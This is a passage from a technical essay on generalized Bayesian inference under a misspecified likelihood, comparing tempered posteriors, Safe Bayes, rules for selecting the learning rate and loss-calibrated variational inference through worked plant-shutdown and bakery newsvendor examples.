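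Suppose the operator measures every loss relative to the cost of a shutdown by subtracting 1 per day. The posterior in the worked example stays the same, but $Z$ rises from 0.475 to 0.784. If an analyst uses this convention for one model and the original convention for a rival, the ratio of their $Z$ values changes by a factor of 1.65 over ten days and about $5\times10^{21}$ over a thousand days.

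Comparisons that use a single loss avoid this problem. For each of 15,608 genetic markers, Bissiri and colleagues compute what they call a general Bayes factor, comparing a model in which the marker affects survival with one in which it doesn't. Both models use the same loss, so any data-only term cancels. For other comparisons, McAlinn and Takanashi recommend forecasting each observation from the earlier ones and adding up a proper score. A data-only term doesn't affect the posteriors used for the forecasts, so it can't affect that total.

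The learning rate $\eta$ also needs a justification that ordinary Bayes does not require. A likelihood is a probability, so its scale is fixed and $\eta=1$ is the natural value, but a loss has units, and $\eta$ has to change with them. If the operator restates the losses of 50 and 1 as 500 and 10 in a weaker currency, the posterior stays the same only if $\eta$ falls from 0.05 to 0.005. Bissiri and colleagues face this problem when they group 16 southern US states by their voting in presidential elections. Two versions of their calibration gave weights of 0.0036 and 0.0012, which they call quite stable. But the first weight is three times the second, and tripling the weight cubes the factor by which the data change the odds, so evidence of 10 to 1 becomes 1,000 to 1. Several methods choose $\eta$ from data, but each targets a particular property, such as good coverage or good prediction,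 so the analyst still has to choose which property matters.

### Is a decision rule enough?

One could reply to McAlinn and Takanashi that the operator needs a decision rather than a belief. The operator can judge a rule by its losses on later readings, and PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the rule however its weights are interpreted. McAlinn and Takanashi largely accept this. They regard Gibbs posteriors as coherent decision rules and mainly ask users to report the loss, the learning rate and the interpretation they intend.

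The reply is convincing when the loss is settled and the rule will be used for one kind of decision. It is weaker when someone wants to reuse the result. Suppose the loss from overheating rises from 50 to 200. An ordinary posterior would stay the same, but the Gibbs posterior has to be recomputed from the original readings. Shutting down is now the better choice even if the average peak is 0, because a 0.6% chance of losing 200 is worse than a certain loss of 1. All three values therefore lead to shutting down and have the same loss, so the update returns the prior, and the weight on an average of 0 goes from 4.3% back to 25%. The readings haven't changed, so neither figure can be the operator's probability that the average peak is 0.

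## What do tempered and safe Bayesian updates repair?

A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power, usually below 1, so that the data count for less. This can widen a posterior that is too narrow, and in some regression problems it stops the posterior from favouring models that fit noise. But with enough data, a tempered posterior concentrates on the same KL-optimal parameter as the ordinary one, so tempering doesn't correct any problems with that parameter.

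### Counting the data for less

The tempered posterior is the Gibbs posterior for the log loss, so $\eta=1$ gives ordinary Bayes:

$$p_\eta(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)^{\eta}\,\pi(\theta)}{\int p(D\mid\theta')^{\eta}\,\pi(\theta')\,d\theta'} .$$

In the misspecified plant, the daily peaks have a standard deviation of 2 but the operator's model assumes 1. With $n$ readings that average $\bar x$, the tempered posterior is normal with

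$$\text{mean}=\frac{1+\eta n\bar x}{1+\eta n},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{1+\eta n},$$

so $n$ readings have the effect of $\eta n$ readings. Suppose that a hundred readings average 0.2, which is a typical error for a hundred readings with this much spread:

| $\eta$ | Readings count as | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.40 |
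| 0.25 | 25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.62 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.71 | −0.79 to 1.99 |

The ordinary interval misses the true mean of 0. Lowering $\eta$ widens the interval and pulls its centre towards the prior mean of 1. The analyst can't have one effect without the other, so a strongly tempered posterior depends heavily on the quality of its prior.

In this example, tempering gives the same posterior as ordinary Bayes with a noise variance of $1/\eta$. At $\eta=0.25$ the operator gets exactly the posterior that the correct standard deviation of 2 would have given. The forecasts are still wrong because they combine the uncertainty about the mean with the model's noise standard deviation of 1 instead of 2. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use a similar normal example and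 note that it is standard Bayes with a rescaled likelihood. The equivalence no longer holds if the model also learns the noise variance $\sigma^2$, because $\eta$ and $1/\sigma^2$ are interchangeable in the exponent of the normal density but not in the factor in front of it.

### The width of the posterior

The plant's best value of 0.25 is an instance of a general formula. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, build on earlier proofs that, with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed $\eta$, the tempered posterior approaches a normal distribution even if the model is wrong. Write $\hat\theta$ for the maximum likelihood estimate. In large samples,

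$$p_\eta(\theta\mid D)\approx N\Big(\hat\theta,\ \frac{1}{\eta n}H^{-1}\Big),\qquad \hat\theta\ \text{varies across datasets as}\ N\Big(\theta^{*},\ \frac1n H^{-1}JH^{-1}\Big),$$

$$H=-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\nabla^2\log p(x\mid\theta^{*})\big],\qquad J=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\nabla\log p(x\mid\theta^{*})\,\nabla\log p(x\mid\theta^{*})^{\top}\big].$$

The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood peaks, and $J$ measures how much its slope varies from one observation to the next. The covariance on the right is called the *sandwich covariance* because $J$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. If the model is right, $H$ and $J$ are equal, the sandwich reduces to $H^{-1}$, and the ordinary posterior is as wide as the estimate's actual sampling distribution. In the plant, $H=1$ and $J=4$, so the estimate has variance $4/n$. The posterior has variance $1/(\eta n)$, which matches at $\eta=H/J=0.25$.

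Since $\eta$ appears only in the covariance, the centre of the posterior doesn't depend on it. Ray and colleagues prove that, for every fixed $\eta$, the mean of the tempered posterior has the same large-sample distribution as $\hat\theta$. An operator who only wants a point estimate therefore gains nothing from tempering when there is plenty of data.

With several parameters, one value of $\eta$ corrects every interval only if $J$ is a multiple of $H$, and usually it isn't. Suppose that the operator improves the model by letting it estimate the variance $v$ as well as the mean, but the true peaks follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails. For the mean, $H$ and $J$ are both $1/v$, so the right learning rate is 1. For the variance,

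$$H=\frac{1}{2v^2},\qquad J=\frac{k-1}{4v^2},\qquad \frac{H}{J}=\frac{2}{k-1},$$

where $k$ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by $v^2$. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 9 for this one, so the right learning rate for the variance is 0.25. If the operator uses $\eta=1$, the 95% interval for the variance contains the true value only about 67% of the time in large samples. If the operator uses $\eta=0.25$, that interval is right but the interval for the mean is twice as wide as it should be.

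A single learning rate generally cannot match the full sandwich covariance, but Jewson describes two methods that can. One adjusts the curvature of the log-likelihood separately in each direction. The other replaces the log-likelihood with a quadratic expression built from its gradient and an estimate of the gradient's variance.

### A regression that fits the noise

A posterior that is too narrow has a fairly mild fault, since its centre may still be in the right place. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example of a more serious fault, in which the ordinary posterior puts most of its weight in the wrong place even though the simplest model contains the best answer and has plenty of prior probability.

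Their data come from coin tosses. On heads, the input is a random number between −1 and 1, and the output is noise with mean 0 and variance 1/20. On tails, the input and output are both exactly 0. The best prediction is thus always 0. The analyst considers polynomials of every degree up to 50, and the only mistake is assuming that the noise has the same variance at every input. The KL-optimal distribution is a flat line at 0 with a noise variance of 1/40, the average of the two true variances. It also has the lowest squared error in the model and gives a correct estimate of that error.

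With a hundred points, the ordinary posterior's average curve wiggles instead of lying flat. A tempered posterior with $\eta\approx0.4$ predicts very well. The ordinary posterior does too if the analyst removes the points at zero, so those points cause the problem even though they lie exactly on the right line.

The main experiments replace the polynomials with up to 50 independent normal inputs, of which only four affect the output. Grünwald and van Ommen report that the ordinary posterior's squared error was about three times the best achievable until the sample reached about a hundred observations. With a hundred inputs instead of 50, recovery took many more observations. When the noise really was constant, the extra inputs made no difference. They infer, but do not prove, that with infinitely many possible inputs the ordinary posterior would never recover.

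Ordinary Bayes favors the complex models because it scores a model by its averaged forecasts. The logarithm of a model's evidence is the sum of its log forecasts for each observation given the earlier ones, and each forecast averages over all the curves that are still plausible. Many points lie exactly at zero, so the curves in a complex model agree there and the averaged forecast is very narrow. Grünwald and van Ommen found that its variance at zero was far below 1/40 after 50 observations. The averaged forecast therefore approximates the uneven noise that no single distribution in the model can express.

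A rough calculation shows how much error this can hide. A forecast with a tenth of the flat line's variance at zero and the same variance elsewhere gains $\tfrac12\log 10\approx1.15$ in log score on each point at zero. On each of the other points, a curve that is off by $b$ loses an extra $20b^2$, so it can miss by 0.24 before the losses cancel the gains. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the forecast could match the flat line's log score with more than twice the squared error.

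For any single normal distribution in the model, this could not happen. Its expected log loss is

$$\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

so a log loss close to the minimum implies a squared error close to the minimum. The formula doesn't apply to an average of several distributions, because the average isn't itself in the model.

### Hypercompression

Grünwald and van Ommen call it *hypercompression* when the averaged forecast has a substantially lower total log loss than the best single distribution in the model. The name comes from coding theory, where log loss is the length of the code needed to store the data.

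An analyst who believes the model should find this almost impossible. Suppose that the data do come from $p(\cdot\mid\theta)$ for some $\theta$ drawn from the prior. The expected value of the ratio $p(D)/p(D\mid\theta)$ is then 1, because the evidence $p(D)$ is a probability density and integrates to 1. A positive quantity with an average of 1 exceeds $e^K$ with probability at most $e^{-K}$, so

$$\Pr\big(\log p(D)-\log p(D\mid\theta)\ge K\big)\le e^{-K}.$$

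In their regression, the averaged forecast was ahead of the best single distribution by more than 30 after about 90 observations. Under the model and prior, the probability of such a lead was below $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion, which shows how badly the assumptions had failed. An analyst can't run exactly this check on real data because the best distribution is unknown.

Whether hypercompression is a fault depends on the purpose of the analysis. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for someone who only wants forecasts with a low log loss. Problems arise for an analyst who wants the regression curve, a low squared error or a reliable estimate of that error. Morningstar and colleagues' objective, discussed in the previous section, rewards a posterior when averaging over the model's distributions gives a better predictive distribution outside the model. Grünwald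 and van Ommen's tempering discourages the same behaviour. The two approaches don't conflict as long as the analyst knows which task the posterior is for.

The example is also extreme, and its designers call it evilly chosen. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points were close to zero instead of exactly zero. With one commonly recommended prior, the ordinary posterior worked well until the designers increased the share of easy points. They leave open whether similar failures occur in real data. An analyst who noticed the uneven noise could also remove the cause by modeling it.

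### The Safe Bayes procedure

The right $\eta$ depends on the unknown true process, so the analyst has to learn it. The obvious Bayesian approach is to choose the $\eta$ whose averaged forecasts have the best sequential log score. This fails in the regression example because it rewards hypercompression, and it tends to pick an $\eta$ close to 1. *Safe Bayes* changes one detail. It scores the individual distributions in the posterior and averages the scores, instead of scoring the averaged forecast:

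$$\hat\eta=\arg\min_{\eta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_\eta(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(x_i\mid\theta)\big].$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments use 25 values from 1 down to $2^{-8}$, each about 0.8 times the one before.
2. For each $\eta$, start from the prior. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, and then record the average log loss of its members on the new one.
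3. Add up the losses for each $\eta$ and select the value with the smallest total. If there is a tie, take the largest.
4. Use the selected $\eta$ to compute the tempered posterior from all the data.

The *mixability gap* is the average of the scores minus the score of the averaged forecast. It is never negative, and it is small when the distributions in the posterior assign similar probabilities to the next observation. The total for each $\eta$ is the loss of the averaged forecast plus a penalty for disagreement, so a learning rate does badly if its posterior stays spread over very different distributions.

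The penalty has to be added up over the whole sequence because a posterior can look settled at any one moment. Grünwald and van Ommen give the example of a fair coin and a model that allows the chance of heads to be only 0.2 or 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After a hundred tosses, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the odds favour one value by at least a million to one, although both are equally wrong. But the favoured value changes as the tosses go on, and each time it does, the posterior passes through a period when both values have substantial weight. Grünwald and van Ommen estimate that the total penalty grows roughly like $\sqrt n$. If the model were right, it should grow only about as fast as a power of $\log n$.

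In their regressions, Safe Bayes was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in the main experiment when the model was right, and far better when it was wrong. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given squared error with the wrong model as with the right one, as expected when half of the points carry almost no information. Common alternatives, including several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data, although choosing $\eta$ by cross-validation with squared error worked.

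The theoretical guarantee is narrower than these results. It applies to the average of the successive tempered posteriors, which concentrates on the KL-optimal distribution. It also requires a limit on how much any two densities in the model can differ at any observation, a condition that normal regression violates.

Safe Bayes also has a blind spot, which the plant example shows. Take a hundred readings and compute the expected total loss of each learning rate, in excess of the loss from always using $\theta^{*}=0$. The last column is for a variant that scores only the distribution at the posterior mean, which Grünwald and van Ommen call the in-model version:

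| $\eta$ | Safe Bayes | In-model version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 13.5 | 6.8 |

On average, the standard version favours $\eta=1$ because the plant's posterior quickly concentrates around 0, which leaves little disagreement to penalize, and a smaller $\eta$ only slows the concentration. The plant's intervals would therefore stay as overconfident as before. The in-model version favours a value near 0.25, but its totals for different values of $\eta$ are so close that chance could easily change their ranking in any one dataset.

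### Rules for choosing η

Several other rules exist, and they give different answers because they have different aims. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compare Safe Bayes with three of them:

- *Information matching*, by Holmes and Walker, sets $\eta$ so that a tempered update on real data moves the prior as much, on average, as an ordinary update would if the model were right.
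- *Bootstrap matching*, by Lyddon and co-authors, sets $\eta$ so that the posterior's limiting spread matches that of a bootstrap, a method that measures the variability of an estimate by repeatedly reweighting or resampling the data. Its formula is $\eta=\mathrm{tr}(HJ^{-1}H)/\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
- *Coverage calibration*, by Syring and Martin, resamples the data many times and computes an interval from each resample. It lowers $\eta$ if the intervals contain the estimate from the full dataset too rarely, and raises $\eta$ if they contain it too often.

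In the plant, with plenty of readings, the rules would give roughly these results:

| Rule | Learning rate | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Bayes | 1 | 67% |
| Information matching | 0.71 | 76% |
| Bootstrap matching | 0.25 | 95% |
| Coverage calibration | 0.25 | 95% |

Information matching gives 0.71 because it measures how far the readings lie from values drawn from the prior. The prior's spread makes the difference between the model's variance and the true one matter less, so a wider prior would push the value closer to 1. Wu and Martin simulated a similar problem, a normal model with the wrong variance. As the true variance grew relative to the assumed one, coverage fell far below the 95% target for Safe Bayes and information matching, while the other two rules kept it there.

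The rankings changed in linear regression with four coefficients. Wu and Martin made the noise depend on the first input, as in Grünwald and van Ommen's example but less drastically, and simulated a thousand datasets for each case. In the severe case, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the top 5% of inputs, 0.01 for the bottom 5% and 0.1 for the rest. Each cell gives the average learning rate and the coverage of the 95% region for all the coefficients:

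| Rule | Mild, 100 observations | Severe, 100 observations | Severe, 400 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration | 0.95, 95% | 0.54, 98% | 0.53, 95% |
| Safe Bayes | 0.92, 94% | 0.75, 87% | 0.78, 84% |
| Information matching | 1.00, 93% | 0.94, 80% | 0.89, 81% |
| Bootstrap matching | 1.18, 89% | 2.45, 38% | 1.25, 69% |

Bootstrap matching went from one of the best rules to the worst, probably because its formula depends on estimates of $H$ and $J$ that are poor when a few observations carry most of the noise. The formula's result also depends on the units of measurement, because it sums over parameters with different units. In the earlier example with an unknown variance, if the true variance is 4, the formula gives 0.92 when the operator measures temperature in degrees and 0.31 in tens of degrees.

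The four rules gave nearly the same estimates, with mean squared errors that matched to two decimal places in each case, as the theory of Ray and colleagues would suggest. With heavy-tailed noise unrelated to the inputs, every rule except bootstrap matching covered the coefficients 94% to 97% of the time. There was little to correct because the right learning rate for coefficients in that setting is 1.

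No rule helped in the third test, which used a logistic regression with the wrong curve to estimate a threshold, the smallest improvement in a medical measurement that patients notice. In the most severe case, the intervals covered the true threshold about 73% to 75% of the time with 100 patients and 23% to 29% with 400. Coverage fell because the KL-optimal parameter implies the wrong threshold, and more data narrowed the intervals around it. A Gibbs posterior that scored the threshold directly covered the truth 93% to 97% of the time with coverage calibration and 59% to 83% with Safe Bayes.

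As Wu and Martin note, the rule designed for coverage unsurprisingly gives the best coverage. They did not compare the rules on prediction, the aim of Safe Bayes. They also point out that nobody has formally proved that coverage calibration works.

### Recent proposals

The older rules require a lot of computation. With 25 learning rates and a hundred observations, Safe Bayes needs 2,500 posteriors, and coverage calibration needs a new one for every resample. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, work with a model of how word meanings change over time, for which fitting a single posterior can take hours. They simulate datasets from each tempered posterior and compare their log-likelihood with that of the real data. An overfitted model makes the real data look too likely. They choose the lowest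 $\eta$ at which the real data don't look significantly less likely than the simulated data, using a 10% threshold.

Their choice improved prediction over ordinary Bayes in every example they studied, but they offer no guarantee and say it is easy to construct cases where the method fails. It fails for the plant because the real readings have four times the variance the model assumes. They look far less likely than simulated readings at every learning rate, so no $\eta$ passes the test.

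Lee and colleagues treat $\eta$ as an unknown quantity with its own posterior. The analyst can't learn it from the same data as the parameters, so they hold out some data for it. *Pooled calibration* measures the joint probability of the held-out data, which favors a tempered posterior with a high density at the KL-optimal parameter. *Product calibration* scores the forecast for each held-out observation separately and adds up the log scores, which favors good prediction.

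The two aims can lead to very different values of $\eta$. For the plant's hundred readings with an average of 0.2, and with unlimited held-out data, pooled calibration would give an $\eta$ of about 0.25, while product calibration would give about 0.0006. At that value, the hundred readings together count for less than a tenth of one reading. The forecast needs extra spread, and this model can provide it only if the mean is left very uncertain.

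Pooled calibration also depends on chance variation in the dataset. If the readings had averaged 0.05, close to the true mean, it would have selected an $\eta$ of about 4, because a narrow posterior would have happened to be accurate. It adjusts the posterior to the observed data, whereas coverage calibration aims for intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate over repeated datasets. In simulations, both versions outperformed ordinary Bayes, and in a large text-analysis problem they selected optimal or nearly optimal values of $\eta$.

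Some work also tries to derive the power from an assumption about the data. Jewson mentions *coarsened* posteriors, in which the analyst conditions on the data being close to the observed values instead of exactly equal to them. He also cites a 2025 result that, in linear regression, specifying only the mean and variance of the outputs leads to a tempered posterior. These derivations give $\eta$ a meaning, but the analyst still has to specify how close the data are or how large the variance is.

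### Forecasts with plenty of data

Lee and colleagues also describe a result from McLatchie and co-authors (2025) that limits how much tempering can affect prediction. As long as $\eta$ stays bounded, the tempered posterior's forecast approaches the *plug-in forecast* $p(x\mid\hat\theta)$ as data accumulate. The plug-in forecast uses the maximum likelihood estimate and ignores uncertainty about the parameter. The choice of $\eta$ therefore matters less and less for prediction.

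The large-sample formula explains why. The posterior's variance is proportional to $1/(\eta n)$, so for any fixed $\eta$ it shrinks to zero and the averaging has nothing left to average. In the plant, the forecast's variance is $1+1/(1+\eta n)$, while the true variance is 4:

| Readings | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=0.25$ | $\eta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.038 | 1.500 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

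To keep the forecast wide, the operator would have to lower $\eta$ in proportion to $1/n$, so that a million readings carried no more weight than a hundred. The posterior would then never concentrate around the mean. With many readings, a fixed $\eta$ leaves the forecast too narrow, and this error affects any decision that depends on the forecast.

This doesn't contradict the gains in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression. It had up to a hundred inputs and often no more than a few hundred observations, so the posterior was far from its limit. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about their own examples, some of which have parameters that only a few observations inform. Tempering helps prediction most when there are many parameters per observation, and least in small models with plenty of data.

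### Learning rates above 1

Most of this work assumes that $\eta$ should be at most 1, and the Safe Bayes grid stops at 1. Around 2020, researchers fitting posteriors over neural network weights found that some image and text classifiers predicted better with $\eta$ well above 1, which makes the posterior narrower than the one Bayes' rule gives. This became known as the *cold posterior effect* because $1/\eta$ corresponds to temperature in physics. For a while it looked like evidence that the Bayesian treatment of neural networks was badly wrong.

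The sandwich formula gives a learning rate above 1 when the data are less noisy than the likelihood assumes. If the plant's peaks had a true standard deviation of 0.5 and the model assumed 1, then $J$ would be 0.25 and the right learning rate would be 4.

One later explanation of the neural-network results is that the people who build image datasets often keep only pictures that several labellers agreed on. If three independent labellers each choose a label with probability $p$, they all choose it with probability $p^3$. A likelihood that treats the label as one person's answer therefore understates the evidence, and raising it to the third power roughly corrects this. Other proposed explanations are data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image), which changes how much the likelihood counts each original, and the simple normal priors that researchers usually put on the weights.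 On any of these accounts, an $\eta$ above 1 compensates for a mistake in the likelihood or the prior.

However, when a rule returns a value above 1, that doesn't prove such a mistake. In Wu and Martin's severe regression case, bootstrap matching gave an average $\eta$ of 2.45, although coverage required about 0.54, and its 95% regions contained the true coefficients only 38% of the time.

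## Which action does each method settle on when the likelihood is wrong?

With enough data, loss calibration and tempering at a fixed learning rate lead to the same action as ordinary Bayes, even when the likelihood is wrong and that action is a poor one. A Gibbs posterior on the decision loss can lead to the best action, but it may do badly on other decisions. A small example with exact answers lets us compare the methods.

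### A baker's morning order

A baker has to decide how many loaves to bake before knowing the day's demand. Let $x$ be the demand and $a$ the number baked, both in hundreds of loaves above or below a usual day. Each customer who leaves without bread costs the baker £0.90 in lost profit, and each unsold loaf costs £0.10. In hundreds of pounds, the decision loss is

$$L(x,a)=0.9\,(x-a)_+ + 0.1\,(a-x)_+ ,$$

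where the subscript $+$ again replaces negative values with zero. This is the check loss, which many researchers call the pinball loss, and operations researchers know the task as the newsvendor problem. One more loaf saves 90p if demand exceeds the order and wastes 10p if it doesn't. The best order is therefore the one that demand exceeds on 10% of days, which is the 0.9 quantile of demand.

Suppose the true demand is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while the baker's model is normal with unknown mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1. The fault is the same as in the plant example, but the action is now a number instead of a choice between two options. The 0.9 quantile of a standard normal distribution is 1.28, so the best order is $2 \times 1.28 = 2.56$. The ordinary posterior settles at $\theta^{*}=0$, where the model's 0.9 quantile gives an order of only 1.28.

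For normal demand with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected loss of an order $a$ under a target quantile $\tau$ is

$$\sigma\big[\varphi(z)+z\,(\Phi(z)-\tau)\big],\qquad z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal. The best order has an expected loss of 0.351 and the order of 1.28 has an expected loss of 0.444, so the wrong standard deviation costs the baker about £9 a day. The baker runs out of bread on 26% of days instead of 10%. The model gives no warning of this, because its own estimate of the expected loss is 0.176.

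### Loss calibration stays at the same order

The simplified version of loss calibration adds $\frac1M R_q(a)$, the expected loss under the approximation $q$ divided by a constant $M$, to the KL divergence from the posterior. Let $q$ be normal with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Its forecast of demand is normal with mean $m$ and variance $1+s^2$, so the best order under $q$ and its expected loss are

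$$a_q=m+1.28\sqrt{1+s^2},\qquad R_q(a_q)=0.1755\sqrt{1+s^2}.$$

When the baker chooses the best order for each $q$, the expected loss does not depend on the mean $m$, because shifting the forecast and the order by the same amount leaves the predicted shortages and waste unchanged. The loss term therefore cannot pull the approximation towards $\theta=1.28$, the value that would lead to the best order. The KL term alone determines the centre, and it puts $m$ at the posterior mean.

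The loss term does favour a smaller $s^2$. With a flat prior and $n$ days of data, the best variance satisfies

$$\frac{1}{s^2}=n+\frac{0.1755}{M\sqrt{1+s^2}},$$

so with $M=1$ calibration has the effect of less than a fifth of an extra day's data. After a hundred days, it lowers the order by about 0.00001, which is in the wrong direction.

In practice, the algorithm holds the order fixed while it updates $q$, so the loss term can shift the centre $m$ towards values of $\theta$ that suit the current order. The loss term's slope in $m$ is at most $0.9/M$ and the KL term's curvature is $n$, so the shift is at most $0.9/(Mn)$. With $M=1$ and a hundred days, that limit is 0.009, while the baker needs a shift of 1.28.

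### What the consistency theorems assume

This holds in general because calibration multiplies the posterior by a factor that depends on $\theta$ and the action but not on the data. The factor therefore only changes the prior, and its effect fades as data accumulate (Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao, 2019, *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes*).

Their version of the method differs from the one that Lacoste-Julien and colleagues proposed. It weights the posterior by the loss instead of by the utility, and it chooses

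$$a_{\text{LC}}=\arg\min_a\,\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\Big\{-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)+\mathbb{E}_q[\log L(\theta,a)]\Big\},$$

where $L(\theta,a)$ is the expected loss of action $a$ when the parameter is $\theta$. For each action, the inner step finds an approximation that leans towards parameter values at which the action does badly. The expression in braces is a lower bound on the log of the expected loss. Minimizing a lower bound on a loss is less reassuring than maximizing a lower bound on a utility, since the true loss may be far above the bound. In the bakery, the leaning moves the centre of $q$ by at most about $1/n$.

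They prove that, for any fixed action, the loss-calibrated posterior converges to a point mass at the true parameter $\theta_0$. They also prove that the actions it leads to end up among the truly best ones. The main assumptions are:

- the data come from the model itself, at the parameter value $\theta_0$;
- the prior is bounded and continuous, and it puts weight near $\theta_0$;
- the expected loss is positive, varies continuously with the action, and does not change too abruptly with the parameter;
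- the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic near $\theta_0$ in large samples;
- the approximating family contains distributions that shrink to a point at $\theta_0$ at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$;
- the set of possible actions is closed and bounded.

The paper proves the same results for ordinary variational inference, so consistency is no reason to prefer calibration.

If the baker uses a normal prior and limits the order to a finite range, the bakery meets all of these assumptions except the one that the data come from $\theta_0$. The proof uses that assumption to bound the average of the likelihood ratio $p(D\mid\theta)/p(D\mid\theta_0)$ by 1. In the bakery, with $\theta^{*}=0$ in place of $\theta_0$, the average ratio for a single day is $e^{1.5\theta^2}$, or about 4.5 at $\theta=1$. This step of the proof therefore fails, but the exact calculation shows that the posterior still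 settles at $\theta^{*}$.

Wang and Blei's theorem for ordinary variational inference covers a wrong likelihood. Instead of a correct model, it assumes that statistical tests can eventually distinguish $\theta^{*}$ from every other parameter value. Loss calibration only changes the prior, so the theorem can probably be extended to it. The loss-calibrated posterior would then concentrate at $\theta^{*}$, and its action would converge to $a_{\text{KL}}$.

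In a companion paper, *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes*, Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019) bound the distance between the chosen action and the best one for a finite sample. The bound is tighter if the expected loss rises steeply on either side of the best action, because small errors in the posterior then change the choice less. Their example is also a newsvendor problem, with exponentially distributed demand, a loss of 0.1 for each missed sale and between 0.001 and 0.009 for each unsold item. The target quantiles therefore range from about 0.92 to 0.99. For ordinary variational inference, the theory limits the error in the estimated minimum loss to a multiple of $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. In 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting, the orders from both methods approached the best order quickly.

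But the simulated demand and the model were both exponential. In the bakery example, the estimated minimum loss approaches 0.176 as the sample grows, while the true minimum is 0.351.

Leaning towards bad outcomes does not by itself make the method robust to a wrong model. Jaiswal and colleagues connect their framework to robust optimization, where the analyst prepares for the worst distribution within some KL divergence of a reference distribution, but they note that their method is not explicitly robust because it relies on the posterior. In the bakery example, moving the centre of the posterior from 0 to 1.28 without changing its width gives a KL divergence of $1.28^2n/2$, or about 82 after a hundred days and 8,200 after ten thousand. Any fixed KL allowance for error around the posterior therefore covers a smaller range of averages as data accumulate.

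### Tempering widens the forecast for a while

With a flat prior and learning rate $\eta$, the tempered posterior is normal with mean $\bar x$, the average of the recorded demand, and variance $1/(\eta n)$. The order is

$$a_\eta=\bar x+1.28\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\eta n}} .$$

Suppose that a hundred days average exactly 0. With $\eta=0.1$, the order is 1.34 and its expected loss is 0.434, so discarding nine tenths of the evidence removes only a tenth of the avoidable loss. With ten thousand days and the same $\eta$, the order returns to 1.28.

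To reach 2.56, the square root must equal 2, so $\eta$ must be $1/(3n)$. All the recorded days together then count as a third of one day, and the posterior for the average has a standard deviation of 1.73 however many days the baker records. Lee and colleagues' product calibration would find an $\eta$ close to this, but the rules that aim for accurate intervals would not.

The flat prior also helps here. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the forecast variance is at most 2 even if the baker ignores the data, so no learning rate can raise the order above 1.81.

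### The Gibbs posterior depends on its loss

Now suppose the baker replaces the log-likelihood with the decision loss. For each value of $\theta$, the model's best order is $\theta+1.28$, and the loss of $\theta$ on a recorded day is the check loss of that order. The expected loss is lowest when $\theta+1.28=2.56$, so the Gibbs posterior settles at $\theta=1.28$ and the baker makes the best order. (This $\theta$ equals the 1.28 added to it only because the true standard deviation is exactly twice the assumed one.) The forecast at this value overstates average demand by 128 loaves, but its 90th percentile is right.

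The learning rate does not affect this limit, but it does affect the posterior's width. *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) makes the general point that a Gibbs posterior concerns the parameter with the lowest long-run expected loss, but its intervals need not contain that parameter at the stated rate. After a hundred days, the estimate of $\theta$ varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.34. The posterior at $\eta=1$ has almost the same standard deviation, so its 95% interval contains the best value nearly 95% of the time. This match is luck, because the right learning rate depends on the units of the loss. If losses were in pounds instead of hundreds of pounds, the interval at $\eta=1$ would contain the best value only about 15% of the time.

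Replacing the likelihood with another loss may not help. Under squared error, $(x-\theta)^2$, the Gibbs posterior settles on the average demand, 0, and the order stays at 1.28. For this model, the Gibbs posterior is identical to a tempered posterior with twice the learning rate, because the normal negative log-likelihood is half the squared error plus a constant.

Much of the work on Gibbs posteriors uses losses that limit the influence of outliers. Jewson lists several, including Huber's and Tukey's losses, which grow more slowly than squared error for distant observations, and alternatives to KL divergence for measuring the distance between the model and the truth. Each can lead to a different parameter when the model is wrong, but in the bakery example they all settle at 0 because the true demand is symmetric around 0 and has no outliers.

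Ignoring outliers may lead to a worse decision. Suppose that demand on ordinary days matches the model exactly, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but one day in twenty is a festival on which demand is around 10. The best order is 1.62. Ordinary Bayes estimates the mean as the overall average of 0.5 and orders 1.78. With a loss that disregards festivals, the estimated mean is near 0 and the order is 1.28, which is further from the best order. This estimate describes ordinary days better, but the baker's costs also depend on festival days.

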